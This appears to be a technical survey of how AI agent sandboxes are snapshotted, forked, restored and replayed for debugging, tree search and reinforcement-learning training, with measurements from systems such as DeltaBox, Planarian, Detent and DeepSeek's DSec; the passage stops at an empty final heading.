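Training also needs many copies of a sandbox. In each training step, the model makes a batch of attempts at a task, each in its own sandbox, and the trainer then updates the model. If these phases run one after another, the GPUs have nothing to do while the sandboxes start. Dong and colleagues express the share of a step in which the GPUs are busy as

busy share = (*G* + *T*) / (*S* + *G* + *T*)

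where *S* is the time to prepare the sandboxes, *G* the time the model spends generating text and *T* the time for the update.

Dong and colleagues measured *G* and *T* for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. With 64 attempts, generation (*G*) took 3.29 seconds and the update (*T*), on four GPUs, took 4.51 seconds. If preparing the sandboxes took 0.1 seconds, the GPUs would be busy for 99% of the step. If it took 5 seconds, they would be busy for 61%. To check the formula, Dong and colleagues ran five full training steps on one GPU, with sandboxes that started from ordinary copies of the files. The formula predicted that the GPU would be busy 26.5% of the time, and they measured 26.2%.

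In these tests, the model generated only a few hundred tokens per attempt. A real coding agent may work through dozens of turns and run commands between them, so preparing its sandbox would take a smaller share of the total time. But a training method that branches in the middle of an attempt would need new copies of the sandbox more often.

Many training systems avoid the idle time by generating new attempts while the update is running, so those attempts come from a slightly older version of the model. Dong and colleagues give a figure for this staleness, which should stay below 1 in verl, a widely used training framework. With 64 attempts, staleness was 0.75 for DeltaBox, 0.80 for Firecracker and 1.11 for CubeSandbox, and more than 2 when copying files or using Docker images. With 16 attempts, the update was so short that every system exceeded the limit, including DeltaBox at 1.61.

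Firecracker came close to DeltaBox in this test because all the copies started from one snapshot. Firecracker had to do the slow step, taking the snapshot, only once, and the restored machines loaded their memory on demand. DeltaBox's advantage is much larger in a search that takes a new snapshot after every step.

### Forking a container without administrator rights

DeltaBox needs a modified kernel, which many company clusters and laptops don't allow. TimeTravelContainer, the gVisor-based system from NVIDIA, doesn't need one and also works on recent Macs and on Windows through its Linux subsystem. It forks all of a container's processes and threads together, so the copy would include the debugging agent's servers and browser.

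Branches share files until one of them writes to a file and gets its own copy. An agent can keep a checkpoint by leaving a paused branch at the point it may want to return to. If memory runs short, TimeTravelContainer can move the branch's private memory to disk and restore the sharing with other branches when it brings the branch back. It can also start a branch on another host, which fetches memory in 1 MiB pieces as the programs need it, although the published tests don't measure this.

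The forks are slower than DeltaBox's, but the programs are far larger. The 1.03-second fork of Innovus, the chip-layout program, was for the smaller of two chip designs. The larger design took 3.01 seconds to fork, compared with 185.7 seconds to save and reload. Guo and colleagues say the fork time is largely independent of the amount of memory. But the larger design used 1.8 times as much memory and took 2.9 times as long, so other state in the container must grow with the design.

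In a second test, an agent repaired violations of manufacturing rules in chip layouts. It normally started a new copy of KLayout, the program that checks the layout, for each candidate repair. TimeTravelContainer saved time by letting the agent prepare one KLayout process and fork it for every candidate, although each fork still loaded its own layout. On the largest design, ten rounds took 2.5 hours instead of 23.7.

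Guo and colleagues report that a single round on this design ran 173 times faster, in 49 seconds instead of 8,527. That figure excludes the one-time preparation, which must have taken about 8,500 seconds, because the total for ten rounds was 9,032 seconds and ten rounds at 49 seconds each account for only about 490. The preparation takes about as long as one round did before, so an agent that needed only one round would gain almost nothing, and the benefit grows with the number of rounds. On small designs, where KLayout starts quickly, the system was about twice as fast.

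All these tests replayed fixed sequences of commands without calling a model. They show how much faster the tools ran, but a full task would speed up less if the agent spent much of its time waiting for the model.

### Saving ordinary containers incrementally

*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Imperial College London that uses standard Linux tools. Planarian runs each sandbox as a container under Podman, a program similar to Docker. It saves processes with CRIU and files with ZFS, a filesystem that can take snapshots without copying data. For each snapshot, it waits for running commands to finish, freezes the container, saves its processes and files, and lets it continue. Like DeltaBox, it can take the snapshot while the model is generating its response.

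CRIU can already save only the memory that has changed, but the first save after a restore has to be a full one, for two reasons. Restoring a process rewrites all its memory, so the kernel marks every page as changed. CRIU also compares the process's start time with the time of the previous save, in case an unrelated process has received the same process ID. A restored process fails this check because it starts later than the save it came from. An agent that often backtracks would therefore need a full save after each rollback.

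Planarian avoids both problems without changing CRIU or the kernel. CRIU can run a script after it has rebuilt the processes and before they start running. Planarian uses this script to clear the marks, which is safe because the memory still matches the saved copy. It then changes the recorded time of the earlier save so that the restored process passes the check. With 8 GB of memory in use, the first save after a rollback was 11 times faster than with CRIU's incremental method.

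On nine system-administration tasks, saving with Planarian after every command added 1% to the completion time, compared with 20% for Podman's full snapshots. On 16 software-building tasks, Planarian added less than 3% and Podman added 59%. Podman is a weak baseline because it exports everything each time, and Jinnan Guo and colleagues did not test Planarian against DeltaBox.

In a tree-search experiment, full snapshots took ten times as long as Planarian's but made the whole search only 9% slower, because each step called the model twice and most of the snapshot saving was done while the model was responding. With a faster model, less of the saving would fit into that wait.

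Planarian also tries to undo changes outside the sandbox. It sends the agent's database requests through a proxy, which records the affected rows before changing them. On a rollback, the proxy uses these records to reverse the changes, starting with the latest. It rejects requests that it can't reverse. On 50 database tasks, the proxy and the snapshots together added 3% to the completion time. A forked sandbox can't use the proxy unless the database supports branches, because otherwise two branches would change the same data.

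In another experiment, an agent playing video games could return to earlier saved states when it lost. In a Mario game, it scored 15 times as much within 100 steps as an agent without snapshots, and in two other games it scored 1.4 times as much. Part of the gain may come from timing, because taking snapshots changes when the game's frames appear. An agent that couldn't roll back, but whose game was saved after every step, also scored higher than one without snapshots.

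### How well the branches are isolated

All three systems save time by letting branches share more than separate virtual machines would.

| System | What a branch is | What the branches share | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | A process with its own view of the files | A virtual machine and its kernel | A modified kernel in the virtual machine |
| TimeTravelContainer | A container with its own process tables, files and network | One gVisor process and its pool of memory | No special rights |
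| Planarian | A Podman container | The host's kernel | CRIU and ZFS |
| Fork of a virtual machine | A virtual machine with its own kernel | The host and its hypervisor | Usually hardware virtualisation |

With DeltaBox, the virtual machine still separates the agent from the host, but the branches inside it share one kernel. A branch that crashes the kernel or uses up the machine's memory can stop the others, and one that exploits a kernel flaw could read or change their work. These risks matter more when many branches run in parallel, for example in training, where each attempt should be independent. A search that explores one branch at a time is less exposed, because DeltaBox kills the current process before it restores another.

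TimeTravelContainer gives each branch its own kernel tables, but the same gVisor process manages them all, so a serious fault in that process would probably affect every branch. Planarian's branches are separate containers, but a kernel flaw could let any of them reach the host. TClone also forks containers, and Huang and colleagues say it can give the forks different security profiles and require approval before a fork commits sensitive changes.

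The choice between separate virtual machines and a shared kernel depends on how often the agent saves. When many copies start from one prepared state, separate virtual machines add little time, as Firecracker's result with 64 attempts suggests, and they isolate the copies better. Sharing a kernel makes the most sense when one user's agent saves after every step, often returns to earlier states, and runs code the user is willing to have in the same machine.

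## Does restoring the machine restore the agent?

Restoring a full snapshot brings back the debugging agent's servers and browser as they were. The agent may still act differently, because much of what determines its next action is outside the virtual machine.

### What the next action depends on

The agent's next action depends on the model's weights and version, the conversation, the random numbers the server uses to pick words (sampling randomness), the harness's state, the sandbox, and the outside world. The table shows which of these a full snapshot contains when the harness runs inside the virtual machine and when it runs outside it.

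| What the next action depends on | In the snapshot, harness inside | In the snapshot, harness outside |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights and version | No, unless the model runs there too | No |
| Conversation | Yes, unless the harness stores it elsewhere | No |
| Sampling randomness | At most a seed that the harness chose | No |
| Harness state, such as approvals and position in the task | Yes | No |
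| Sandbox memory, processes and disk | Yes | Yes |
| Outside world | No | No |

Even a saved conversation may differ from what the model read. In Anthropic's hosted service, the harness can select or rearrange events from the stored log before passing them to the model. To give the model the same input again, an operator needs the exact prompt the harness sent.

The server can change that prompt too. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard template for Llama 3.2, an open-weight model, inserts a date into the prompt. When the paper's tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts produced different outputs on different GPUs, in comparisons that otherwise showed no differences. An agent restored a day later could get a changed prompt for the same reason.

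### When the conversation and the machine don't match

Wu and colleagues tested what happens when only part of an agent's state is restored. They took 50 command-line tasks that an agent had solved, interrupted each run once at a random point, and tried to recover it. In one version of the test, they replayed the model's remaining recorded responses, and in the other, a live model took over.

| What the agent recovered | Solved with recorded responses | Solved with a live model |
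|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 6% | 28% |
| Conversation and files | 48% | 34% |
| Nothing (started again) | 100% | 100% |

Recorded responses can't adapt to lost state, so they fail whenever a later command needs it. A live model can reinstall a missing package, which probably explains the rise from 6% to 28%. But with the files restored, the live model did worse than the recorded responses. Wu and colleagues suggest that its repairs took it further from the original run. The gap is only seven tasks, so some of it may be chance. Starting again always worked, but the median task took 1.55 times as long with a live model and 1.81 times as long with recorded responses.

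The machine can also be newer than the conversation. OpenAI's software for developers uses a live sandbox if there is one, and otherwise uses the sandbox recorded in the saved `RunState`. A developer who supplies both an old `RunState` and a live sandbox therefore continues an old conversation on a machine that has since changed. The debugging agent might then apply a fix that is already in place.

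Temporal, which makes software for long-running workflows, reduces this risk with a fork that copies the workspace and the conversation history together. The new run can use a different sandbox provider. But the fork copies only files from the sandbox, so the debugging agent would have to restart its servers, even though they appear as running in the conversation history.

### Restoring with a newer model

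If an operator restores a six-month-old snapshot and the harness now calls a newer model, that model continues the older model's conversation. It may interpret the same history differently or abandon a plan the older model had partly carried out.

The harness may also contain workarounds for the older model. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached its context limit, so the company made the harness reset the model's context. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have this problem, so the resets became useless. Restoring a snapshot that includes the harness would bring them back. An operator who keeps the harness outside the snapshot can update it separately, but has to check that the new version still reads the old saved state correctly.

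### Three meanings of replay

People use "replay" for three different procedures. In the first, an operator restores a snapshot and lets the agent continue with new calls to the model. In the second, the operator reruns the recorded commands without calling the model. In the third, deterministic replay, a system logs every unpredictable input during the original run and later feeds those inputs back, so that the machine repeats the run instruction by instruction.

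Suppose the debugging agent's first fix deleted a local database. If the operator restores the earlier snapshot and lets the agent continue, it may choose another fix and leave the database alone. Rerunning the recorded commands will probably delete the database, but `pip install` may now fetch a newer package and the staging service may return a different response. Deterministic replay supplies the original download and response from the log, so the deletion happens the same way every time.

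Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a log of every model call, tool call and result. A log like this is enough to rerun the commands, but deterministic replay would also need a record of when each process in the sandbox ran and of every byte that arrived over the network.

### Logging every unpredictable input

ReVirt, a system from 2002, replayed entire virtual machines to investigate break-ins. Its logging software ran beneath the virtual machine, so an intruder who took over the guest's kernel couldn't alter the log.

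ReVirt started each replay from a copy of a switched-off machine's disk. Most instructions give the same result when run from the same state, so ReVirt didn't need to log them. It logged data from outside the machine, such as network packets, key presses and clock readings. It also logged the exact moment of each interrupt, a signal that makes the processor break off its current work. It didn't need to log disk reads, because the replay rebuilt the disk's contents as it went.

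The timing of interrupts matters because it can decide which of two programs changes a shared value first. The address of the interrupted instruction doesn't identify the exact moment, because a loop can run the same instruction many times. ReVirt recorded both the address and the number of branches (instructions that can make a program jump to another instruction) the processor had executed since the previous interrupt. During replay, the machine ran at full speed until it was about 128 branches short of the recorded count. It then stopped each time it reached the recorded address until the branch count matched.

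ReVirt's logging slowed the tested programs by at most 8%, and a day of ordinary desktop use produced 0.2 GB of logs. In one test, ReVirt replayed a session with 15 million system calls and 55,000 interrupts without deviation. But it supported only one processor. A sandbox with several virtual processors would also need a record of the order in which they accessed shared memory, which is much harder to collect.

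One advantage of ReVirt's method for agents is that a replay would not need the model, so it would work even after the provider had withdrawn it. The log would already contain the input that arrived over the network, which is the model's responses if the harness runs inside the virtual machine, or the harness's commands if it runs outside.

The method couldn't show what the model would have done in a different situation. ReVirt let an investigator leave the replay at any point and run new commands on the machine, but the replay couldn't continue from there because the log no longer matched the machine's state. Similarly, if an investigator edits one line of an agent's prompt, the recorded response is no longer a response to that prompt.

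### Reusing a recorded procedure

*Get Experience from Practice* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses "record and replay" more loosely. Its design, AgentRR, records a person or an agent doing a task and summarises the recording as an "experience" that guides later runs. A detailed experience lists exact clicks and works only while the screen layout stays the same. A general one describes the plan and leaves the individual actions to a model. For example, a large model could record a task once, and a small model on a phone could then repeat it.

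AgentRR also has check functions that stop the agent from exceeding agreed limits, for example by making a payment the user hasn't confirmed. Feng and colleagues don't aim for an exact repeat, because later tasks and environments will differ from the recorded ones. A successful replay is evidence that the procedure still works, but it can't help an investigator establish what happened in the recorded run.

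### Why a model can answer differently at temperature zero

An agent that continues freely has to call the model again. The model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability. Even at a setting called temperature zero, where the server always picks the most probable token, the same prompt often produces different responses because of rounding.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, a 16-bit number format that many servers use, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first rounds to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that rounds to 1 again.

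A GPU adds thousands of such numbers and divides the work among its cores, so the result depends on the order of the additions. Yuan and colleagues attribute the varying order to the scheduling of parallel threads, a common explanation. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* disputes this, because a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times produces identical bits each time. The order changes mainly because the server processes several users' requests in a batch and divides the sums differently when the batch size changes, so the response to one user depends on how busy the server is.

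To show the effect, Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes another cause that is likely to affect restored agents. A server processes a prompt in bulk, generates the response one token at a time, and caches intermediate results for the next turn. If the cache is gone when an operator restores the agent, the server has to process the whole conversation in bulk, including the model's earlier responses. This can group the additions differently, even on an idle server with the same GPU.

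Such small differences change the response only when two tokens are nearly tied. In one case that Yuan and colleagues examined, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another. Once the chosen tokens differ, each run continues from different text, and the responses can diverge further.

Yuan and colleagues ran models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the standard deviation of accuracy on a mathematics competition was 9 percentage points, though the competition had only 30 problems, so this is fewer than three answers. Its response length varied by about 9,000 tokens. On a larger set of problems, more than 90% of its responses diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2% in a 32-bit format.

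Many of these divergences don't affect the final answer. When Xin and colleagues changed only the load on a standard server, the answer changed on 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%. But an agent has many more chances to diverge. If each of 50 turns independently had a 2.5% chance of a different action, about 72% of runs would diverge somewhere. A small change in wording can also matter outside the sandbox. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) warns that a bank may treat a reworded payment request as a new payment.

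### The cost of getting the same answer again

Xin and colleagues write a model's output as

*y* = *F*(*x*, *s*; *M*, *D*, *T*; *B*)

where *x* is the prompt, *s* the seed for random sampling, *M* the model's code and weights, *D* the deployment (including the software version and GPU type), *T* a set of fixed settings and *B* the state of the batch. Inference is batch-invariant if the output stays the same for every *B*.

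Thinking Machines Lab did this by fixing the order of the additions regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. On a smaller model, its early version took 42 seconds to generate 1,000 short responses (55 before some improvements), compared with 26 on the standard server.

One request that needs a repeatable answer can also slow down the others in its batch. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which 11 requests ran together and only one needed a repeatable answer. The whole batch had to use the slower method, and throughput fell by 56%. The LLM-42 system instead generates text at full speed and rechecks only the requests that need to be repeatable. *CoRun* (2026) found that this works well when such requests are rare, but is slower than ordinary batch-invariant inference when every request needs rechecking, as in model evaluation.

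The newest results show a much smaller slowdown. Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast GPU routines are already batch-invariant, and that outputs vary because the server switches between routines as the batch changes. Their system, Detent, fixes the choice of routine in advance. On two models, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as a standard server, while the servers' built-in repeatable modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. It also reproduced randomly sampled responses exactly when the seeds were fixed. With so little slowdown, an operator who runs the model could reasonably leave batch-invariant inference on for every agent.

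Moving to another type of GPU can still change the response, because each generation does its arithmetic slightly differently. LayerCast, from Yuan and colleagues, makes differences rare by storing the weights in 16 bits but calculating in 32. Cooper and colleagues tested it with seven matrix multiplications on three types of GPU, and none gave identical bits on all three. Their own method also fixes the order and type of arithmetic, and with it all seven results matched on all three types. Whole models ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as with LayerCast. The method covers the layers that do most of the calculation but leaves others, such as attention, unchanged.

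To get the same response months later, an operator therefore has to keep the model's weights and record the GPU type, software version and settings alongside the snapshot. If the model is behind a company's API, the operator can't control most of this.

### What a replay can establish

If the debugging agent deleted a database, a deterministic replay can show which command did it and what the agent had received beforehand. Every replay ends the same way, so to estimate how likely the deletion was, an investigator would restore the snapshot many times, let the agent continue freely, and count how often it deletes the database.

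Finding the cause usually takes a comparison. The investigator might suspect a misleading error message, remove it from the prompt, and count how often the agent makes the deletion with and without it. Batch-invariant inference rules out server load as the reason for any difference. But a single changed response would still be weak evidence, since almost any edit to the prompt can change the output when two tokens are almost equally likely.

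| Kind of replay | Did it happen? | How often does it happen? | What caused it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore and continue freely | Shows only that it can happen | Yes, with enough runs | Yes, by comparing many runs with and without the suspected cause |
| Run the recorded commands again | Shows what the commands do now, which may differ from what they did then | Only for failures that don't depend on the model's choices, such as an unreliable test | Shows whether the commands alone are enough to produce the result |
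| Deterministic replay | Yes, if the log is complete | No, because every replay is the same | Traces the events inside the machine, but not why the model chose its actions |

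## What do search and training gain from forked sandboxes?

An operator with spare computing time can run an agent N times on the same task and keep the best result, a method called best-of-N. Each run is a full, independent attempt in a fresh sandbox, and the only snapshot needed is one of the prepared starting state that all the runs share. But every attempt repeats the early work, even if it goes the same way each time.

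Forking a sandbox from an intermediate state lets several attempts share the earlier steps instead of repeating them. Suppose a task takes 40 steps, and the first 30 set up the machine and reproduce a bug. Eight full attempts take 8 × 40 = 320 steps. If the agent does the first 30 steps once and eight forks each do the last 10, the total is 30 + 8 × 10 = 110 steps. In general, *N* forks that share the first *k* steps save (*N* − 1) × *k* steps, which here is 7 × 30 = 210.

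The forks also share any mistake in those 30 steps. Suppose the first 30 steps go well half the time, and the last 10 then succeed 30% of the time. Eight full attempts have a 73% chance of at least one success, compared with 47% for eight forks of a single start. Adding more forks can't raise the 47% above 50%. Combining forks with a few fresh starts works better in this example. Three separate starts with eight forks each succeed at least once 85% of the time and take 330 steps, about as many as the eight full attempts.

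Guo and colleagues point out that an agent that has to relaunch a heavy tool each time it backtracks will either explore fewer alternatives or lose a lot of time.

### Tree search on a coding task

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) uses the results so far to choose where to branch next. Each node in its tree is a saved state, and each link is an action that led from one state to another. The search repeats four stages:

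| Stage | What the search does | What happens to the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Picks a promising node | Restore of that node's snapshot |
| Expansion | Asks the model for a new action and runs it | Checkpoint after the action |
| Evaluation | Scores the new state with tests or a judge model | Sometimes a restore, to remove files the tests left |
| Backpropagation | Adds the score to every node on the path back to the root | Nothing |

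Many searches select nodes with the UCT formula, which gives each child of a node the value

UCT = *W* / *n* + *c* × √(ln *P* / *n*)

where *W* is the total score of all visits to the child, *n* the number of those visits, *P* the number of visits to its parent and *c* a constant. The first term is the child's average score. The second is larger for children that the search has rarely tried, and a higher *c* gives it more weight.

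Suppose the debugging agent's search has continued six times from the state where the bug appears. It has visited the dependency upgrade three times (average score 0.6), the backend change twice (0.5) and the frontend change once (0.3). With *c* = 1, the values are 1.37, 1.45 and 1.64, so the search restores the frontend branch, which it has visited least. With *c* = 0.5, they are 0.99, 0.97 and 0.97, so it returns to the dependency upgrade.

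In tests by Dong and colleagues, 30-round searches averaged 26.4 checkpoints and 27.8 restores, or about one of each per round. A slow restore therefore delays the search nearly every time it picks a node.

These tests used the method from *SWE-Search* (Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues, 2024), an early application of MCTS to repairing code. A language model evaluates the intermediate states. After a code search, for example, it checks whether the search terms suited the problem and, above all, whether the code found is related to the problem. Dong and colleagues report that the method solved more tasks than a single run without branching.

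SWE-Search used Git to save and branch the code, but Git doesn't undo changes to installed packages or running servers. In Planarian, Jinnan Guo and colleagues replaced Git with snapshots of the whole sandbox and ran the search on command-line tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna. They measured how long the search took, but not whether a current model solves more tasks this way.

### The same search on different sandboxes

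Columbia's DAPLab has compared success rates as well as speed. Its StateFork software gives agents one set of commands for building, saving and restoring a sandbox, so the same agent can run unchanged on Docker, Firecracker, gVisor or DAPLab's own Waypoint.

DAPLab used StateFork for its TerminalBench comparison and ran the same MCTS algorithm on every system. Twenty independent attempts per task solved under 30% of the tasks after more than two hours, and MCTS on Waypoint eventually solved more. The same search gained little on Docker, so the algorithm alone can't explain the result on Waypoint.

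With Podman and CRIU, each restore lost the terminal's state, which DAPLab says confused the agent. Commands in a terminal often depend on earlier ones that changed the current directory, set a variable or activated a Python environment. If a restore loses these settings, the next command may fail, and the search could give a good branch a low score.

DAPLab's *Waypoint* (2026) describes a system that saves files with OverlayFS and processes with CRIU, and keeps a persistent terminal session. The terminal device has to survive the restore along with the shell process attached to it. DAPLab tested its own system, so the results need independent confirmation.

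### What a branch should remember

A fork can inherit its parent's conversation as well as its files, but the conversation may lead it back to the same ideas. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent eight times on an optimisation problem and got final scores from 68 to 100. More computing time did little to close the gaps. The researchers mapped the submitted solutions by similarity and found that each run had mostly stayed in one region, refining its early ideas.

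Their remedy, fork-and-flush, starts four agents from scratch and continues with the one that scores highest. After a third of the budget, and again after two thirds, it copies the leading agent's files to four new agents with empty conversations and continues with the best of them. Each agent in these three rounds gets about 6% of the total budget, so the rounds use about 72% of it, and the method discards three quarters of that work.

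It still did better than the alternatives at equal cost. Cai and colleagues tested it on 13 long research and engineering tasks with GPT-5.6-terra and GPT-5.5, scaling each task's scores from 0 to 1. They tested forking and clearing the conversation separately on 11 of the tasks.

| Method | Average on 13 tasks | Average on 11 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One long run | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Best of four shorter runs | 0.54 | – |
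| Clearing the conversation only | – | 0.55 |
| Forking only | – | 0.57 |
| Fork-and-flush | 0.78 | 0.71 |

Fork-and-flush had the highest average on every task except one in cryptanalysis, where a single long run did best. The method copies only files, so an operator could use it without memory snapshots. But it needs an automatic grader that scores every branch reliably, and many tasks don't have one.

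Planarian does nearly the opposite after a rollback. It extends the agent's prompt with a description of the restored state and the outcomes of earlier attempts, so that the agent won't repeat a failure. Both approaches could be right in different settings, because a note about a failed command is useful a few minutes later, but a conversation from hours of work on one idea may make it harder for the agent to try another.

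*TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise in which the model, rather than a formula such as UCT, chooses where to resume. In one role, the model sees a short summary of every saved state, picks a state and writes an instruction for the next stretch of work. In the other role, it carries out the instruction and sees only the history of its own branch. For coding tasks, each saved state includes a snapshot of the code repository.

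TreeFlex solved 54.9% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, while FoldAgent, which manages long conversations differently, solved 43.3%. Both were trained from the same 9-billion-parameter model, but they differed in their prompts and training tasks as well as in how they branched, so the gap doesn't show how much the snapshots contributed.

### Keeping one branch and discarding the rest

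After several forks finish, the agent has to bring one result back into its main workspace. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) proposes a "branch context" for this, a private view of the files together with a group of processes. The original workspace becomes read-only when the branches start. The first branch to succeed commits its changes to the original, and its siblings become invalid. A branch can also create its own branches, which commit only to their immediate parent.

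Wang and Zheng's BranchFS applies this to files. When a branch first changes a file, BranchFS copies the file into the branch's private folder, and if the branch deletes a file, BranchFS leaves a marker there. To commit, BranchFS applies the deletions and then the changed files to the parent. Creating a branch took about 0.3 milliseconds whether the workspace had 100 files or 10,000, and committing 1 MB of changes took 2.1 milliseconds.

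BranchFS doesn't save the contents of memory or undo actions outside the sandbox. Wang and Zheng designed a Linux system call, `branch()`, that would fork memory and reliably stop the losing branches' processes, but they hadn't implemented it when they published the paper.

Committing the first branch that succeeds suits a task with a clear pass or fail, but it favors the fastest solution. If the debugging agent's backend change passes the tests a minute before a cleaner fix in the frontend, the cleaner fix is lost. The library that accompanies BranchFS therefore has another mode that waits for all the branches and commits the one with the highest score.

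The agent might prefer to combine two branches that each fixed part of the bug. Git can sometimes merge text files, but the states of two running machines can't simply be merged, because each has reused the same resources for different purposes. Process number 812 might be a test runner in one fork and a browser in the other. Both may have written different data to the same free area of memory, and other parts of memory point to it. A copy-on-write system can find the pages that differ, but it has no rule for choosing the right version of each, and mixing them would probably crash the programs.

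Disks have the same problem if the forks copy them block by block, since the two machines may have written different files to the same free blocks. Even changes to files that merge without conflicts can fail to work together, for example if one fork upgrades a package and the other adds code that relies on the old version. A safer method is to keep one machine, apply the other fork's code changes to it as a patch, restart the servers and run the tests again.

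### Branching during training

Reinforcement learning also compares several attempts at one task, but it uses them to update the model. A common method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model makes a group of attempts from the same starting state, and each receives a reward, for example 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. GRPO then calculates an advantage for each attempt:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

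If one attempt out of four passes, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successful attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58, so training makes the actions in the successful attempt more likely and those in the others less likely. If all four pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same advantage. An agent that diagnosed a bug correctly and then made a typing error in the fix is penalised for the diagnosis too. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem with Tree-GRPO. The model first makes *M* full attempts. The trainer then picks *N* random steps in each attempt and has the model continue from each to a new ending. It can repeat this *L* times. Two endings from the same step share everything before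 it, so any difference in reward must come from what happened afterwards.

On average, a new branch starts halfway through an attempt and costs half as much as a full one. If a full attempt costs *B*, then

number of attempts = *M* × (1 + *L* × *N*)

expected cost = *M* × *B* × (1 + *L* × *N* / 2)

Two full attempts with two branches each therefore give six attempts for the price of four. (The paper's own cost formula omits *M* from the branching term, but the budgets it reports fit the version above.)

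Tree-GRPO sums two advantages, one from comparing an attempt with others in the same tree and one from comparing it with all attempts at the task. Training collapsed when only the first was used and each tree had few branches. Ji and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions that require several searches. The table gives the percentage of exact answers, with the best tree arrangement for each budget.

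| Budget, in full attempts per question | Independent attempts | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.9% | 31.6% |
| 4 | 31.8% | 36.8% |
| 8 | 31.4% | 36.4% |
| 16 | 33.9% | 37.3% |

The tree method did better with a budget of 4 than independent attempts did with a budget of 16. Its lead was smaller on questions that needed only one search, where there is little to share.

The agents in these experiments could use only search engines, so the trainer could return to an earlier step by truncating the text. Training a coding agent this way would require forking its sandbox at random points during an attempt. The trainer would have to save the sandbox at every step or rerun the earlier commands, and Ji and colleagues' results don't include that overhead.

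TreeFlex instead uses GRPO to compare whole searches, treating each search and all its branches as one attempt. Training on branched attempts can waste GPU time, because a simple trainer reprocesses the shared beginning for every branch. The KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes "Tree Training", which removes this repetition.

### DeepSeek's sandbox platform

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek trains and tests its agents on a platform that Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*. One unit of DSec has about 160 machines and runs about 3 million sandboxes a day, with up to 380,000 at once. A single job can request 32,000 sandboxes. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report on one of the company's models, training the V4.1 generation raised demand to millions of sandboxes at once.

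DSec offers four kinds of sandbox. Short tasks run in reusable containers that are kept ready, and most software tasks each get their own container. Firecracker microVMs provide stronger isolation for security tasks, and full virtual machines run systems such as Android.

DeepSeek uses snapshots to prepare these environments. An agent sets up a sandbox interactively, and DSec saves the changes to the sandbox's disk as a new starting point for training. The snapshot can also include leftover data by accident. If the reference answer to a task is still on the disk, every agent that starts from the snapshot can look for it. DeepSeek therefore removes leftover data before saving and uses separate accounts for building and training.

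Pause-resume protects long attempts from interruptions. DeepSeek's scheduler often takes GPUs away from a training job for other work. Before V4.1, this stopped the agent's harness but not its sandbox. The system then rebuilt the harness's state from a log of commands, reusing their recorded results so that no command ran twice. The harness now also runs on DSec, outside the GPU machines, and the training job reconnects to it after an interruption.

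While a job has no GPUs, DSec pauses the job's sandboxes to free their memory. It freezes a container's processes and moves their memory to disk. For a microVM, it saves a full snapshot and stops the Firecracker process. The next request to a paused sandbox resumes it.

Dong and colleagues note that DSec, one of the largest known training platforms, doesn't roll back running sandboxes. It therefore uses saved state mainly to start attempts quickly and preserve them through interruptions, and it has reached its current size without branching in the middle of an attempt.

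### Running an action before the model requests it

Forking can also save time within a single attempt, because the system can run a predicted next action while the model is still generating the actual one. *BunshinRL* (Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2026) uses this speculative execution in training, where tasks recur and the model often repeats earlier requests. A small model predicts the next action from earlier attempts, and the system runs it in a fork of the sandbox.

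Suppose the debugging agent has just edited the backend, and in earlier attempts it usually ran the tests next. The system starts the tests in a fork while the model generates its response. If the model requests the tests, the agent continues in the fork, where the results are ready or nearly ready. Otherwise, the system discards the fork and runs the requested action in the original sandbox. The system can also guess several actions in a row, but one wrong guess invalidates those that follow.

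BunshinRL speculates only on attempts that are likely to be slow, because a training batch often has to wait for its slowest attempt. It also saves the sandbox state after common sequences of actions. A later attempt that begins with the same sequence can skip those actions and continue from the saved state. Together, these methods shortened the time to complete a batch by 23% without lowering the rewards.

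The forks share unchanged memory. Without sharing, a batch of 256 sandboxes with 4 GB each would need 1 TB. On a set of web tasks, BunshinRL's peak memory use was 43% lower than AgentENV's. Open Source For You reports that AgentENV is the platform for training Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model.

Speculation is safe only for actions whose effects stay inside the sandbox. If the system wrongly guesses that the agent will send an email and sends it from a fork, discarding the fork won't unsend it.

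### When branching doesn't pay

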